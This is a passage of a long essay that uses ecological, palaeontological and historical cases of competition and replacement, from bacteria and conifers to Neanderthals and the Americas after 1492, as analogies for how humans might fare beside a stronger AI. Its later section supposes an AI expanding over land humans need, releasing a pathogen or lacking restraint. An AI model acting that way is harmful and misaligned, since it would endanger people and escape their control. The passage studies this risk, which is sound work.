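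Something like this happened on glass plates that the researcher Duplakov sank in a lake near Moscow, as Gause describes in his review. Tiny animals called *Vorticella* soon covered the plates. Threads of algae then grew over the *Vorticella* and blocked the currents that brought them food, and the number of *Vorticella* fell. In autumn the algae died off and *Vorticella* multiplied again. If summer had lasted for years, the algae might have eliminated *Vorticella* from the plates.

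A harsh environment can also keep competitors from filling the available space. *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Savile, 1960) reports that related Arctic plants with extremely similar needs often grow side by side. Cold and other physical conditions often matter more there than competition does.

Competition theory allows more coexistence than the competitive exclusion principle suggests. Armstrong and McGehee's *Competitive Exclusion* (1980) traces the principle to a model that Volterra published in 1928. Later theorists extended it into a rule that the number of coexisting species can't exceed the number of resources. In an earlier paper, *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources* (1976), Armstrong and McGehee showed that attempts to prove this rule had all assumed a linear relationship between resources and growth. They dropped that assumption and built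 a model in which any number of species could coexist on four resources. Counting resources therefore isn't enough to rule out such coexistence, though the model doesn't show that it is common.

People sometimes keep competitors together on purpose. Gause quotes an account of commercial yoghurt, which needs a mixture of several bacteria. If a dairy keeps starting new batches from old ones, the balance shifts and the product is soon spoiled. Manufacturers therefore grow each species separately and then mix them. The weaker bacteria survive in yoghurt because manufacturers keep adding them, much as mountain gorillas depend on guards and vets.

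The most surprising case of coexistence comes from an experiment that seems designed to produce a single winner. In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Every day, his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into a fresh flask of liquid containing a little glucose. With no other sugar, no seasons and no predators, one might expect the fittest lineage in each flask to replace all the others again and again.

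Benjamin Good and colleagues tested this in 2017 by sequencing DNA from samples taken every 500 generations, up to generation 60,000. In most of the twelve populations, two lineages had formed and coexisted for very long periods while both continued to evolve, even though selection was intense throughout. In the best-studied flask, one lineage grows quickly on glucose and releases acetate as waste, which creates a niche for a second lineage that is better at consuming acetate.

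### Competitors that change their niches

In another of Lenski's flasks, coexistence was temporary. After about 31,000 generations, some of the bacteria evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical that had been in the liquid from the start. These bacteria multiplied until they greatly outnumbered those that could not eat it. The older type survived as a minority for more than 10,000 generations and then died out.

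The competition equations don't allow for such a change, because they treat K₁, K₂, α and β as fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a few weeks in a test tube, but much less so for an agent that can invent new ways of using land, energy or materials. Bacteria needed tens of thousands of generations to start using citrate, whereas engineers can redesign a machine to run on a new fuel within a few years.

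In the worked example, suppose the newcomer's technology improves and its capacity rises from 1,000 to 1,500, while β stays at 0.05. The number of incumbents falls from 51 to 26. At a capacity of 2,000, the incumbents disappear, even though each newcomer takes no more from them than before.

But the effect on the incumbents depends on where the extra capacity comes from. If the newcomers double their capacity by using something that the incumbents don't need, the average newcomer takes only half as much from the incumbents, and β falls to 0.025. The incumbents then stay at about 51. An AI economy that grew by building solar farms in space would be closer to this second case, and one that grew by covering farmland would be closer to the first. We can't tell which is happening from the size of the newcomers' economy.

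Newcomers can also start in one niche and later move into another, as humans did when they spread into chimpanzee habitat. So starting in different niches protects the weaker form in the long run only if the stronger one can't or won't expand beyond its original niche.

The weaker form can also change its niche. Hardin notes that a business facing a stronger competitor may offer a slightly different product. People could similarly move into work or places that AI had less use for, but this would help them only if they adapted faster than the AI expanded.

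Competitors may help each other for a while. In the first days of Gause's experiment, *P. caudatum* grew slightly better with *P. aurelia* than without it, apparently because there were too many bacteria at first and the second species helped to thin them out. Gause had to make β negative to fit the data from those days. By the second day of growth, food was running low and he had made β positive again.

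## New and old groups in the fossil record and in invaded ecosystems

Gause's experiments lasted weeks and Lenski's have lasted decades, but the fossil record covers hundreds of millions of years. That is long enough for competitors to evolve new ways of living, and for even a slight disadvantage to eliminate a group. Palaeontologists have used fossils to study how often newcomers outcompeted and replaced older groups. They usually count species, or genera (sets of closely related species), because fossils rarely show how many individuals were alive at once. A reported decline therefore usually means that a group had fewer species or genera, not necessarily fewer individuals.

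### How one group can follow another

The palaeontologist Michael Benton reviewed claims about competition between groups in *Progress and competition in macroevolution* (1987) and contrasted two patterns of replacement. In the *double wedge*, the old group declines gradually while the new one expands. Competition would produce this pattern, but other causes could too. In the second pattern, a catastrophe removes the old group and the new one moves into the space it left.

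Mammals and dinosaurs are the best-known example of replacement after a catastrophe. Mammals lived beside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, and most stayed small. Very large mammals evolved only after an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and killed all the dinosaurs except some of the birds. Mammals' later success is poor evidence that they were better competitors, because they had done so little to displace dinosaurs before the impact.

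In 1991 Michael Rosenzweig and Robert McCord proposed a third pattern, *incumbent replacement*. The newcomers are better competitors, but they can't get established while the incumbents occupy the available places. When something other than competition kills the incumbents, the newcomers' competitive advantage lets them take the vacant places and hold them.

Even a perfect double wedge doesn't prove that one group harmed the other, because a change in climate could have hurt one and helped the other. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*, a study of meat-eating dogs, adds that researchers need evidence that the two groups used similar resources.

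Recent studies therefore look at the rates behind the totals. If a group has D species, and each gives rise to new species at a rate λ and dies out at a rate μ, then

dD/dt = (λ − μ)D

Competition should lower the older group's speciation rate (λ) or raise its extinction rate (μ) as its rival becomes more diverse. Researchers estimate both rates from fossils, allowing for gaps in the record, and then test whether the rival's diversity predicts them better than temperature does. A group can also disappear without an unusual rise in extinction. If μ is 0.2 per million years and no new species appear, 30 species dwindle to one in about 17 million years.

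### Brachiopods and clams

Brachiopods are sea animals that look like clams, with two shells, and many live and feed on the seabed in similar ways. They were more diverse than bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels, until the Permian–Triassic mass extinction about 252 million years ago, but bivalves have since overtaken them. Many palaeontologists thought bivalves had outcompeted brachiopods until Stephen Jay Gould and Bradford Calloway argued in 1980 that the two groups were "ships that pass in the night" and that the mass extinction had simply reset their starting positions.

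Jack Sepkoski later defended the competitive explanation with a model much like the competition equations, except that it counted kinds of animal rather than individuals. The model required brachiopods to decline well before the mass extinction, and bivalves to diversify more slowly as they approached a limit. But Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, found that brachiopods were still very diverse shortly before the extinction and that bivalves have diversified rapidly over the last 66 million years.

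Guo and colleagues used more than 330,000 fossil records covering nearly 6,000 genera. During the mass extinction, brachiopods died out at almost twice the rate of bivalves and lost several whole orders, while all the main groups of bivalves survived. The surviving brachiopod orders, together with new ones that appeared later, had regained their earlier diversity by the Middle to Late Jurassic, even though bivalves were common by then.

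When bivalves were more diverse, fewer new genera of both brachiopods and bivalves appeared. Guo and colleagues think mass extinctions explain this, although the brachiopod data alone would suggest competition. Each extinction left few genera in either group, and new ones then evolved quickly. In long intervals without a mass extinction, the link between bivalve diversity and new brachiopods disappears.

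They also separated the bivalves that live on the surface of the seabed, as most brachiopods do, from those that burrow into it. The diversity of the burrowers, rather than that of the surface-dwellers, tracked the appearance of new brachiopods, even though the surface-dwellers should have been the closer competitors. The burrowers' diversity also tracked the appearance of new bivalves of both types.

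Temperature affected bivalves and brachiopods differently. The sea became extremely hot after the mass extinction, but bivalves began to recover at once. Brachiopods took about two million years longer, and most of their new genera appeared as the water cooled.

Lee Hsiang Liow and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2015, using another method. They found that new brachiopods appeared after bivalve extinctions, as one would expect if the two groups competed. Guo and colleagues reply that brachiopod extinctions had the same effect in that analysis, so the same disasters could explain both results.

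Bivalves can still harm brachiopods locally. In cage experiments, Thayer found that mussels raised the death rate of brachiopods, especially when predators were absent. But in some parts of the ocean today, brachiopods are much more abundant than bivalves, perhaps because where animals settle depends largely on chance.

Guo and colleagues' case against competition is most convincing for the period they studied in most detail, up to the end of the Jurassic about 143 million years ago. Bivalves later diversified much faster than brachiopods, and nobody has established what limited the brachiopods. Brachiopods have lost most of their share of the two groups' combined diversity, but they have survived the 250 million years since the end-Permian extinction.

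### Where competition may have caused extinction

The fossil record of North American dogs provides further evidence of competition. The dog family appeared there about 40 million years ago and had three main subfamilies. Two are extinct, and the third includes wolves, foxes and domestic dogs. In *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids* (2015), Daniele Silvestro and colleagues concluded that competition from distantly related but ecologically similar animals affected the dogs' history more than climate or changes in body size.

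Alisson (2015), in *Competition for resources caused extinction of canid lineages*, reports that Silvestro's team analysed about 1,500 fossil finds from 120 species of dog, and 744 from 115 species in five other carnivore families. One subfamily, the bone-crushing dogs, grew larger until they resembled an older subfamily, the hesperocyonines, which then died out faster, between 20 and 10 million years ago. Cats arrived from Eurasia about 20 million years ago, and extinction rates rose in both subfamilies as the cats became more diverse. The bone-crushers, which had numbered 30 to 40 species, disappeared about 4 million years ago.

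The cats do not seem to have harmed the subfamily that includes wolves and foxes. The researchers think its members lived differently enough from the cats to avoid competing with them. If so, the cats helped to eliminate two existing groups but not a third, closely related one, as competition theory would predict if the groups' niches overlapped with the cats' to different degrees.

Cats may have arrived later than this account assumes. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* describes a "cat gap" that ended when cats reached North America about 10 million years ago. If that date is right, cats arrived too late to explain why the hesperocyonines had already been dying out faster for up to 10 million years.

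A newer study, *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation* (2026), weakens the claim that one subfamily of dogs drove another to extinction. It estimated which dogs had lived in the same places at the same time, and used measurements of their bodies, skulls and teeth to judge how similar their ways of life were. Counting the species in a rival group, by contrast, treats each of them as a competitor, even if it lived thousands of kilometres away or ate different food. Closer competition slowed the appearance of new species early in the family's history, but the researchers found no link between competition and extinction. They found no effect of temperature either. The study measured competition only within the dog family, so it provides little evidence about the cats.

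For plants, the best-known case for competition is the decline of conifers as flowering plants spread. Flowering plants rose to dominance between 125 and 80 million years ago. In *The rise of angiosperms pushed conifers to decline during global cooling*, Condamine, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) found that conifers began dying out significantly faster 100 to 110 million years ago and have continued to do so since. They used fossils and family trees that other researchers had dated with the DNA of living conifers. In their comparison, the spread of flowering plants explained the decline better than temperature, atmospheric carbon or the passage of time.

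One of their models makes the conifers' extinction rate depend on A, the proportion of flowering plants:

μ = μ₀ × e^(βA)

In their supplementary results, Condamine and colleagues report average estimates of 0.216 per million years for λ, 0.202 per million years for μ₀ and 0.077 for β. In this model, without flowering plants, λ is larger than μ and the number of conifer species grows by about 1.4% every million years. If A rose to 1, μ would rise by 8% to 0.219, and the number of species would slowly decline. It would take nearly 300 million years to halve, though small errors in the estimates would change that figure a lot.

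The statistics don't clearly separate the effect of flowering plants on conifers from that of climate. Condamine and colleagues compared their models using AICc, a score that improves with a model's fit to the data and worsens with its complexity. A difference of two points is weak evidence and ten is strong. The flowering-plant model beat the temperature model by about two points on one set of family trees and about four on another. In the fossil data, more conifers died out both as flowering plants spread and as the climate cooled.

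*Angiosperms versus gymnosperms in the Cretaceous* (Birks, 2020) describes the alternatives to competition as falsified, which seems too strong. The timing does favour competition, because the conifer extinction rate rose more than 30 million years before the cooling of the last 66 million years. But according to Botany One's *Flowering plants spelled the end of gymnosperm dominance*, extinctions outpaced the appearance of new conifer species only during those 66 million years, and cooling appears to have contributed.

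Birks describes research showing that most of the main modern group of ferns diversified after flowering plants had spread, perhaps because the new forests gave them more places to live. In another analysis, flowering plants had almost no effect on the long-term history of ferns, and changes in climate and geology drove fern extinctions. Birks thinks there is relatively little evidence that one group displaced another, and very little for plants.

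Conifers also still cover much of North America and Eurasia, despite having far fewer species than flowering plants. *Gymnosperm Resprouting* gives about 600 species of conifer and more than 350,000 of flowering plant. Condamine and colleagues think flowering plants pushed conifers out of the warm tropics. The Bennettitales, another group of seed plants without flowers, died out altogether, according to *Insights on the persistence of pines (Pinus species) in the Late Cretaceous*.

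The group with the most species may not dominate a landscape. *The stepwise rise of angiosperm‐dominated terrestrial ecosystems* describes Colombian fossils from near the end of the dinosaurs' time in which flowering plants were the most varied group. Conifers still seem to have dominated the canopy.

### The weight of microbes

Bacteria and other single-celled organisms were the only life on Earth for most of the history of life. They are still abundant after hundreds of millions of years beside plants and animals, which makes them the most impressive example of older forms lasting alongside larger and more complex ones.

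In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo published estimates of how much carbon the main groups of living things contain. *The sizes of life* calls their work the most comprehensive synthesis of such estimates. *The Woody Planet* puts the total at about 550 billion tonnes, with about 450 billion in plants and only 2 billion in animals, including humans. The remainder is nearly 100 billion tonnes, about fifty times as much as in all animals, and is mainly in bacteria, other microbes and fungi. These figures are uncertain because researchers must extrapolate from samples to the whole planet.

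Humans contain 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, or about one part in 9,000 of the carbon in living things, assuming that 8 billion people weigh 50 kg each on average and that 15% of that weight is carbon.

Trees, bacteria and people rank differently by weight, number and control. The trunks and stems of trees contain about 315 billion tonnes of carbon, over 5,000 times as much as people do. There are about 3 trillion trees, or some 380 for every person, and bacteria vastly outnumber both trees and people. But people decide whether many forests stand. A form can therefore make up most of the living matter on Earth without having any control over what happens to that matter.

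People have far less control over bacteria than over forests. Doctors can cure an infection, but nobody could rid the world of bacteria, and people would die without the ones that recycle nutrients. Many bacteria live on materials that animals can't use, or inside animals' bodies. The arrival of animals gave bacteria new niches as well as new competitors.

Bacteria are a poor comparison for humans partly because they are such a broad category, which survives if any of its members do. A great many kinds of bacteria have probably died out unnoticed. The surviving subfamily of dogs also kept losing species, but it lasted because new ones replaced them. Humans are a single species, and the survival of other primates would do little to make up for human extinction.

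Survivorship also biases the choice of examples. People think of bacteria, brachiopods and conifers because these groups are still here. If 100 old groups met stronger rivals and 90 died out, anyone who looked only at living things would find ten cases of coexistence and no failures. The fossil record contains some of the failures, but soft-bodied animals and microbes leave few fossils. Palaeontologists may introduce the opposite bias by choosing the most dramatic replacements to study. These cases show that both outcomes are possible, but not how often newcomers eliminate older groups.

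### Introduced species

Invasions avoid part of the survivorship problem. When people bring a species to an island, ecologists often know what lived there before, so they can count losses as well as survivors. They also have many invasions to study. At least 37,000 species have established themselves outside their native range, and more than 3,500 of them spread and do harm, according to *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species*.

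*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that introduced species were among the causes of extinction for 261 of 782 animal species (about a third) and 39 of 153 plant species (about a quarter). In both groups they were the most frequent cause, ahead of hunting, harvesting and farming. In 2023 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, found that invaders had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%.

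*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* compares introduced plants, mammals, reptiles, fish, molluscs, earthworms and insects, and concludes that predators are much more likely than competitors to cause extinctions. Species found only on islands are the most vulnerable, since many have little experience of mammals that hunt or graze, and they have nowhere to escape to. Feral cats alone have caused at least 14% of vertebrate extinctions on islands, according to *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions*.

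In 2003 the ecologist Mark Davis found little evidence that competition from introduced species often drives long-established ones to extinction. In 2008 Dov Sax and Steven Gaines examined plants on oceanic islands, where people have introduced species for centuries. On average, these islands had gained about as many wild-growing foreign plant species as they had native ones. Competition from the newcomers had caused few native extinctions, whereas most native plants would have disappeared if the islands had already been full and each arrival had pushed out a native species.

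The number of species in a place can rise while native species lose part of their share. Some newcomers also benefit other species. *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions* cites zebra mussels, which greatly reduce the number of native bivalve species but increase the diversity of other invertebrates. Local losses can also be severe without any species going extinct worldwide. In one study, introduced fire ants cut the diversity of native ants by 70%.

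Sax and Gaines asked whether the small number of plant extinctions is misleading. Species may already be headed for extinction but take centuries to disappear, which ecologists call an *extinction debt*. If a plant starts with a million individuals and an introduced competitor shrinks its population by 0.5% a year, about 370,000 remain after 200 years, and the last one dies after nearly 2,800 years. A predator that reduced an equally large population by 20% a year would eliminate it in just over 60 years.

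This difference in speed could explain why ecologists have seen predators cause many extinctions and competitors cause few. Most introductions are recent, and a count of extinctions misses plants that are still common but will eventually die out. But the count would also be low if most native plants were going to survive in smaller numbers, as competition theory allows when niches differ. The rarity of extinctions so far is therefore good evidence that competition usually works slowly, but weaker evidence that it usually doesn't cause extinction.

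A better test of extinction debt is whether a native population keeps falling or levels off after the invader has filled the area. Finding out takes many generations. For a tree that lives 200 years, ecologists may have seen only one generation grow up beside the invader.

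## What happened when people with stronger technology spread

*Homo sapiens* has also been an invasive species, spreading from Africa to every continent except Antarctica. Its body changed little on the way, so it spread mostly through tools, weapons and shared knowledge. This makes human expansion the nearest known case of an agent becoming dominant through technology. Its effects on other populations ranged from extinction to enormous growth.

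### Large animals

By about 11,700 years ago, at least 37 genera of large animals, around 80% of the total, had disappeared from North America. In the 1960s Paul Martin blamed *overkill*, meaning that newly arrived hunters multiplied quickly and killed animals that had not learned to fear them. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* describes several versions of the idea. In the "blitzkrieg" version, the hunters wiped out the animals in only a few centuries. In the "sitzkrieg" version, fire, disease and broken-up habitat did much of the damage.

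The best evidence that people caused the extinctions of large animals is the pattern of losses across the world. According to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, wherever *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, the well-dated extinctions happened around the time of its arrival or later. Those places also had the worst losses. Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived beside evolving humans for a very long time, lost less. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* by comparing losses country by country over the last 132,000 years.

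The main rival explanation is the changing climate at the end of the ice age. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* found that declines in North America's large animals correlated with changes in climate, not with human population growth, which is a problem for the blitzkrieg version. But a few hunters can do great harm to slow-breeding animals, so population size is only a rough guide to the amount of hunting. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* considers a third explanation, in which climate weakened animal populations and people finished them off, or the reverse.

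*Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* used 659 dated fossils and found no link between drought and the extinctions in Australia as a whole. It estimates that the large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. Hunting could have caused even such a slow extinction. If hunters killed one animal in a thousand each year beyond what births replaced, a population of a million would be down to its last animal after about 13,800 years, and no hunter would have noticed the decline.

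People reached New Zealand around 1300, long after the last ice age ended, and the moas, a group of giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries. So people were able to wipe out large animals without a major change in climate, although that doesn't prove they did so everywhere.

Human hunters were also dangerous to their prey because they had other food. A predator that lives on one kind of prey starves when that prey becomes rare, which gives the prey a chance to recover. When mammoths became rare, people could live on fish, plants and smaller game and still kill the last few they met.

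### Livestock

Other large animals multiplied under human control. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, but there are now about 1.5 billion cattle. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimate that livestock contain about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, about fourteen times as much as all wild mammals.

By population, cattle are among the species that have gained most from human expansion, but farmers decide what they eat, when they breed and when they die. Beef cattle often go to slaughter before they are two, though they could live to fifteen or twenty. Breeding has changed some animals so much that they could not survive without people. Most commercial turkeys, for example, are too heavy to mate, so farmers inseminate them.

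Butler expected machines to treat people as people treat livestock, and thought this would suit people fairly well. The history of livestock supports his expectation that a useful species will survive, but gives little support to his view that it will live well. A species' numbers can also fall once it is no longer useful, as the number of horses did after cars arrived.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. They are a closer comparison for modern humans than mammoths or cattle because they also made tools and hunted large animals. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* estimated that the two overlapped in Europe for 3,000 to 5,000 years. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) now puts the overlap at 5,000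 years or more.

Modern humans and Neanderthals interbred, and 2–3% of the ancestry of people outside Africa is Neanderthal. Sümer and colleagues dated the mixing using the genome of a man whose remains were found in a cave at Ranis, Germany. Chromosomes swap pieces in every generation, so stretches of Neanderthal DNA get shorter over time. The length of his stretches implied that he lived 56 to 98 generations after the mixing, or roughly 1,600 to 2,800 years. Radiocarbon dating puts his life between 43,400 and 46,580 years ago, so the mixing happened about 45,000 to 49,000 years ago.

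In *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024) got a similar date from more than 300 ancient and modern genomes. They place the main mixing about 47,000 years ago and think it lasted about 7,000 years, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Unraveling Human History* (2024).

Modern humans eventually replaced the Neanderthals everywhere, but the Neanderthals outlasted some early groups of modern humans. The man from Ranis belonged to a population of only a few hundred people, which left no known descendants. Several other early groups also died out or contributed very little to later populations.

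One explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance is that inbreeding had weakened them. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, using DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France shortly before Neanderthals disappeared. They found no sign of recent inbreeding in their best-preserved genome, and harmful mutations were not significantly more common in late Neanderthals than in early ones. A test on so few genomes could miss a small change, but the results make steady genetic decline an unlikely main cause.

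Small numbers may still have contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. Their breeding population was much smaller than that of modern humans, and a few bad winters can wipe out a small group. But Neanderthals had survived for almost 400,000 years before modern humans spread through Europe, so their small numbers probably made them vulnerable to something new.

Competition with modern humans is an obvious possible cause of the Neanderthals' extinction, since both hunted in the same regions, but it would be very hard to detect. If there were 10,000 Neanderthals when modern humans arrived, their population had to shrink by only about 0.2% a year to die out in 5,000 years. For a band of 25, that is a net loss of one person every 22 years. Slightly worse hunting or a slightly higher death rate among children could cause that decline without any fighting.

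Absorption into modern human groups may also have contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. All 13 genomes from modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago contain Neanderthal DNA. But researchers have also studied the genomes of 16 Neanderthals from roughly the last 10,000 years before Neanderthals disappeared, and none had a recent modern human ancestor. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest that the children of mixed couples may have grown up mainly among modern humans. If so, Neanderthal groups lost children they needed. But the same pattern could arise if mixed children born to Neanderthal groups were less likely to survive, or if mixing affected only a few Neanderthal groups that nobody has sampled.

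More than 6 billion people now carry some Neanderthal DNA. If 2% of their ancestry is Neanderthal, they carry as much Neanderthal DNA as 120 million Neanderthals would, far more than ever lived at one time. By Hendrycks's information-centred standard, this is a success. But the DNA survives in scattered pieces, and the Neanderthals' way of life and whatever languages they had are gone. Humans and AI could not even mix this way, because they cannot have children together.

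### Foragers and farmers in Europe

Farming reached central Europe from the southeast about 7,500 years ago, and most of the farmers were migrants or their descendants. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* reports that new populations replaced foragers across almost all of Europe as farming spread. In the lower Dnipro valley in Ukraine, however, people kept much the same ancestry for over 4,000 years.

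Some populations that replaced others were later replaced themselves. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) found that farmers replaced foragers in Denmark about 5,900 years ago, with little mixing. Roughly a thousand years later, people with ancestry from the grasslands north of the Black Sea replaced those farmers. In 2015, Haak and colleagues had found the same later migration in Germany, where one group got about three quarters of its ancestry from the grassland herders.

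A change in ancestry doesn't show that anyone killed the earlier inhabitants. Imagine 1,000 foragers whose numbers stay constant while farmers in the same region grow from 1,000 to 49,000, because a field feeds more people than the same area of forest. If the two groups then merge, the foragers contribute only 2% of the combined ancestry. Geneticists would see an almost complete replacement, although the foragers never declined. Massacres and epidemics could produce the same result, so archaeologists need other evidence to tell these histories apart.

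Some foragers kept their way of life long after farmers arrived. In *2000 Years of Parallel Societies in Stone Age Central Europe*, Bollongino, Nehlich and colleagues (2013) compared DNA with chemical traces of diet in the bones of people buried between about 6,000 and 5,000 years ago in the Blätterhöhle, a cave at Hagen in Germany. One group had eaten mostly farm animals, and its members' DNA came from both farmers and foragers. The other had lived largely on freshwater fish, and all its members had maternal lines typical of foragers.

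By then, farming had been in the region for around 2,000 years. The fish-eaters seem to have lasted by eating fish, which the farmers mostly ignored, much as competition theory would predict. The two groups shared a burial place and may have traded. In the Philippines and parts of Africa, foragers have often traded meat for crops from neighbouring farmers.

Bollongino and colleagues looked only at DNA that passes from mother to child, so they would have missed any farmers among the fish-eaters' fathers. The separation eventually ended. Foraging seems to have lasted in central Europe until about 5,000 years ago, according to University College London's *European hunter-gatherers and immigrant farmers* (2013), and people there still carry foragers' genes. Some of the last foragers may have become farmers, in which case their families continued after foraging ended.

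### The Americas after 1492

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 published estimates in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* and concluded that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. By 1600 there were about 6 million, a fall of 90%. Both figures are uncertain. The middle half of their estimates for 1492 runs from 45 to 78 million, and they deliberately included every earlier estimate without judging its quality.

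Disease caused most of the deaths. Smallpox, measles and influenza were new to the Americas, and a new disease often killed 30% of a population. If eight diseases each killed 30% of the remaining people, about 6% of the original population (0.7⁸) would survive. Few diseases spread from the Americas to Europe, probably because most of the worst ones came from farm animals, and the Americas had few of those.

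Disease was only one cause of the population decline. The Spanish also enslaved people, fought them and moved them by force, while sickness left too few healthy adults to harvest crops or nurse the ill. Koch and colleagues explain that hunger and social collapse probably made the epidemics deadlier and reduced births. Europe lost 30–50% of its people to the Black Death in the fourteenth century, but it faced one disease instead of many and was not conquered while it recovered.

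This collapse looks very different from the competition equations, where newcomers displace incumbents by using up what they need. Koch and colleagues estimate that 56 million hectares of farmland, about nine tenths of the total, went out of use and began to return to wild vegetation, and there were far too few Europeans to use it. Spanish colonists also wanted living workers, but millions died anyway, which shows that newcomers can destroy most of a population they would prefer to exploit.

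Indigenous peoples survived, and about 42 million indigenous people lived in Latin America in 2010, according to the World Bank. But most had lost control of their land and government. In some places dispossession continued long after the worst epidemics, and their legal rights did little to stop it.

### Copying the stronger side

In 1853 an American fleet under Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan could not resist the steamships, and by 1858 it had signed treaties that exempted foreigners from its courts and limited its power to tax imports. China had suffered similar treatment after losing a war with Britain, and many Japanese feared the same would happen to their country.

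The government that took power in Japan in 1868 in the name of the emperor Meiji set out to copy what made the Western powers strong. It sent leading officials to tour the United States and Europe, hired thousands of foreign experts, and built railways, shipyards, schools and a conscript army. Foreigners lost their exemption from Japanese courts in 1899. Japan defeated Russia in 1905, and by 1911 it had full control of its tariffs.

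Japan kept its independence but changed a great deal to do so. The samurai, who had ruled the country, lost their stipends and their right to wear swords, and some of them died in a rebellion in 1877. Japan also copied the stronger countries by conquering others, and annexed Korea in 1910.

The Cherokee of the southeastern United States adopted some of the settlers' institutions but still lost their land. By 1828 they had their own writing system, a constitution modelled partly on the American one, and a newspaper. Georgia claimed authority over their land, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in the Cherokee's favour. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 soldiers drove out about 16,000 Cherokee, of whom perhaps a quarter died.

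Japan had several advantages over the Cherokee besides skill in copying. It had more than 30 million people and was surrounded by ocean. The Western powers wanted its trade more than its land, whereas Georgia's settlers wanted Cherokee farms, and gold had been found nearby. Disease also weakened Japan less. Koch and colleagues list a smallpox epidemic there in 735 that killed about 30% of the population, so the Japanese had been exposed to the disease more than a thousand years before Perry arrived.

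### Peoples who avoid contact

Some peoples have survived by avoiding outsiders. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 groups in ten countries that refuse contact, 95% of them in the Amazon. These groups know that outsiders exist, and many use crossed spears or traps to warn them off. They have good reason to do so, because in the Brazilian Amazon disease typically kills more than 80% of a people after first contact.

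The safety of uncontacted peoples depends partly on something they can't control, which is whether outsiders have a use for their land. About 500 Hongana Manyawa live without contact in the forests of Halmahera, an Indonesian island. The forests offered them some protection until industry wanted the nickel underneath, which companies are now mining. Logging threatens nearly 65% of uncontacted groups, and mining more than 40%.

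The other is restraint. International law gives these peoples a right to their land and to be left alone, and Brazilian officials guard some of the territories. But governments often enforce the law weakly, and drug traffickers and illegal gold miners ignore it. Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, warns that more than 90 groups could disappear within ten years if the threats continue. The organisation has a reason to stress the danger, but the risk from disease alone makes its warning plausible.

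### What could protect people from a stronger AI

Refuges would help people for as long as an AI had easier places to expand. It might prefer deserts for solar power or cold regions for data centres, and leave farmland until later. But a refuge protects people only while the stronger side has no use for the land, as the Hongana Manyawa have found. An AI that could use almost any land, or that needed the sunlight falling on all of it, would leave very few refuges.

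Cattle were protected by their usefulness to people, which mammoths lacked. Usefulness could also protect people from an AI that needed human labour or skill. But the Spanish case shows that even when the stronger side needs the weaker one, it can still cause harm that it doesn't intend or can't stop.

Japan's example of copying foreign technology is harder to apply to AI. Japanese engineers could learn to build a steamship because they had the same kind of brain as its inventors. A country that lagged behind its rivals in AI might catch up by copying their software and running it, but that would help one group of humans against another. If the danger came from AI systems themselves, people who handed more decisions to their own AI would be adding to it. Copying also took Japan decades, and people might not have that long if AI improved quickly.

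Disease caused most of the deaths in the Americas, where the population fell by 90%. European settlers brought those diseases by accident, which an AI would not do, so the collapse is a poor estimate of what would happen to people who met a stronger AI. An AI could still release a pathogen deliberately, or its industry could poison or overheat the places where people live.

An AI's restraint could in principle protect people however strong the AI was, even if they weren't useful to it. Among humans, though, restraint has often come late; laws to protect uncontacted peoples followed centuries of conquest. The people who guard the forests can also imagine themselves in the place of those who live there, while an AI might have no such sympathy unless its developers managed to give it some. Restraint also has to bind everyone strong enough to do harm. A government that forbids contact can't protect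 a people from miners it doesn't control. Similarly, a careful AI might not be able to protect humans from a careless one.

The speed of the encounter may matter as much as any of these protections. Large animals in Africa lived beside humans whose weapons improved over hundreds of thousands of years, and more of them survived than in the Americas, where the animals had no time to adapt to hunters who were already skilled. Humans can adapt much faster than elephants because they can change their laws and habits instead of their instincts, but they would still need some warning.

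## What became of older technologies

Japan escaped conquest partly by replacing its old ships and weapons with new ones. People make smaller replacements all the time, and there are often good records of what happened to the older technology. Some older technologies vanished and others became less common, but a surprising number are more widely used now than before they had a rival.

### The substitution curve

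Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a formula for how a new technology takes over a market. They assumed that once a new way of meeting a need has won a few per cent of the market, it goes on to win the rest. If f is the new technology's share, then

f / (1 − f) = e^(s(t − t₀))

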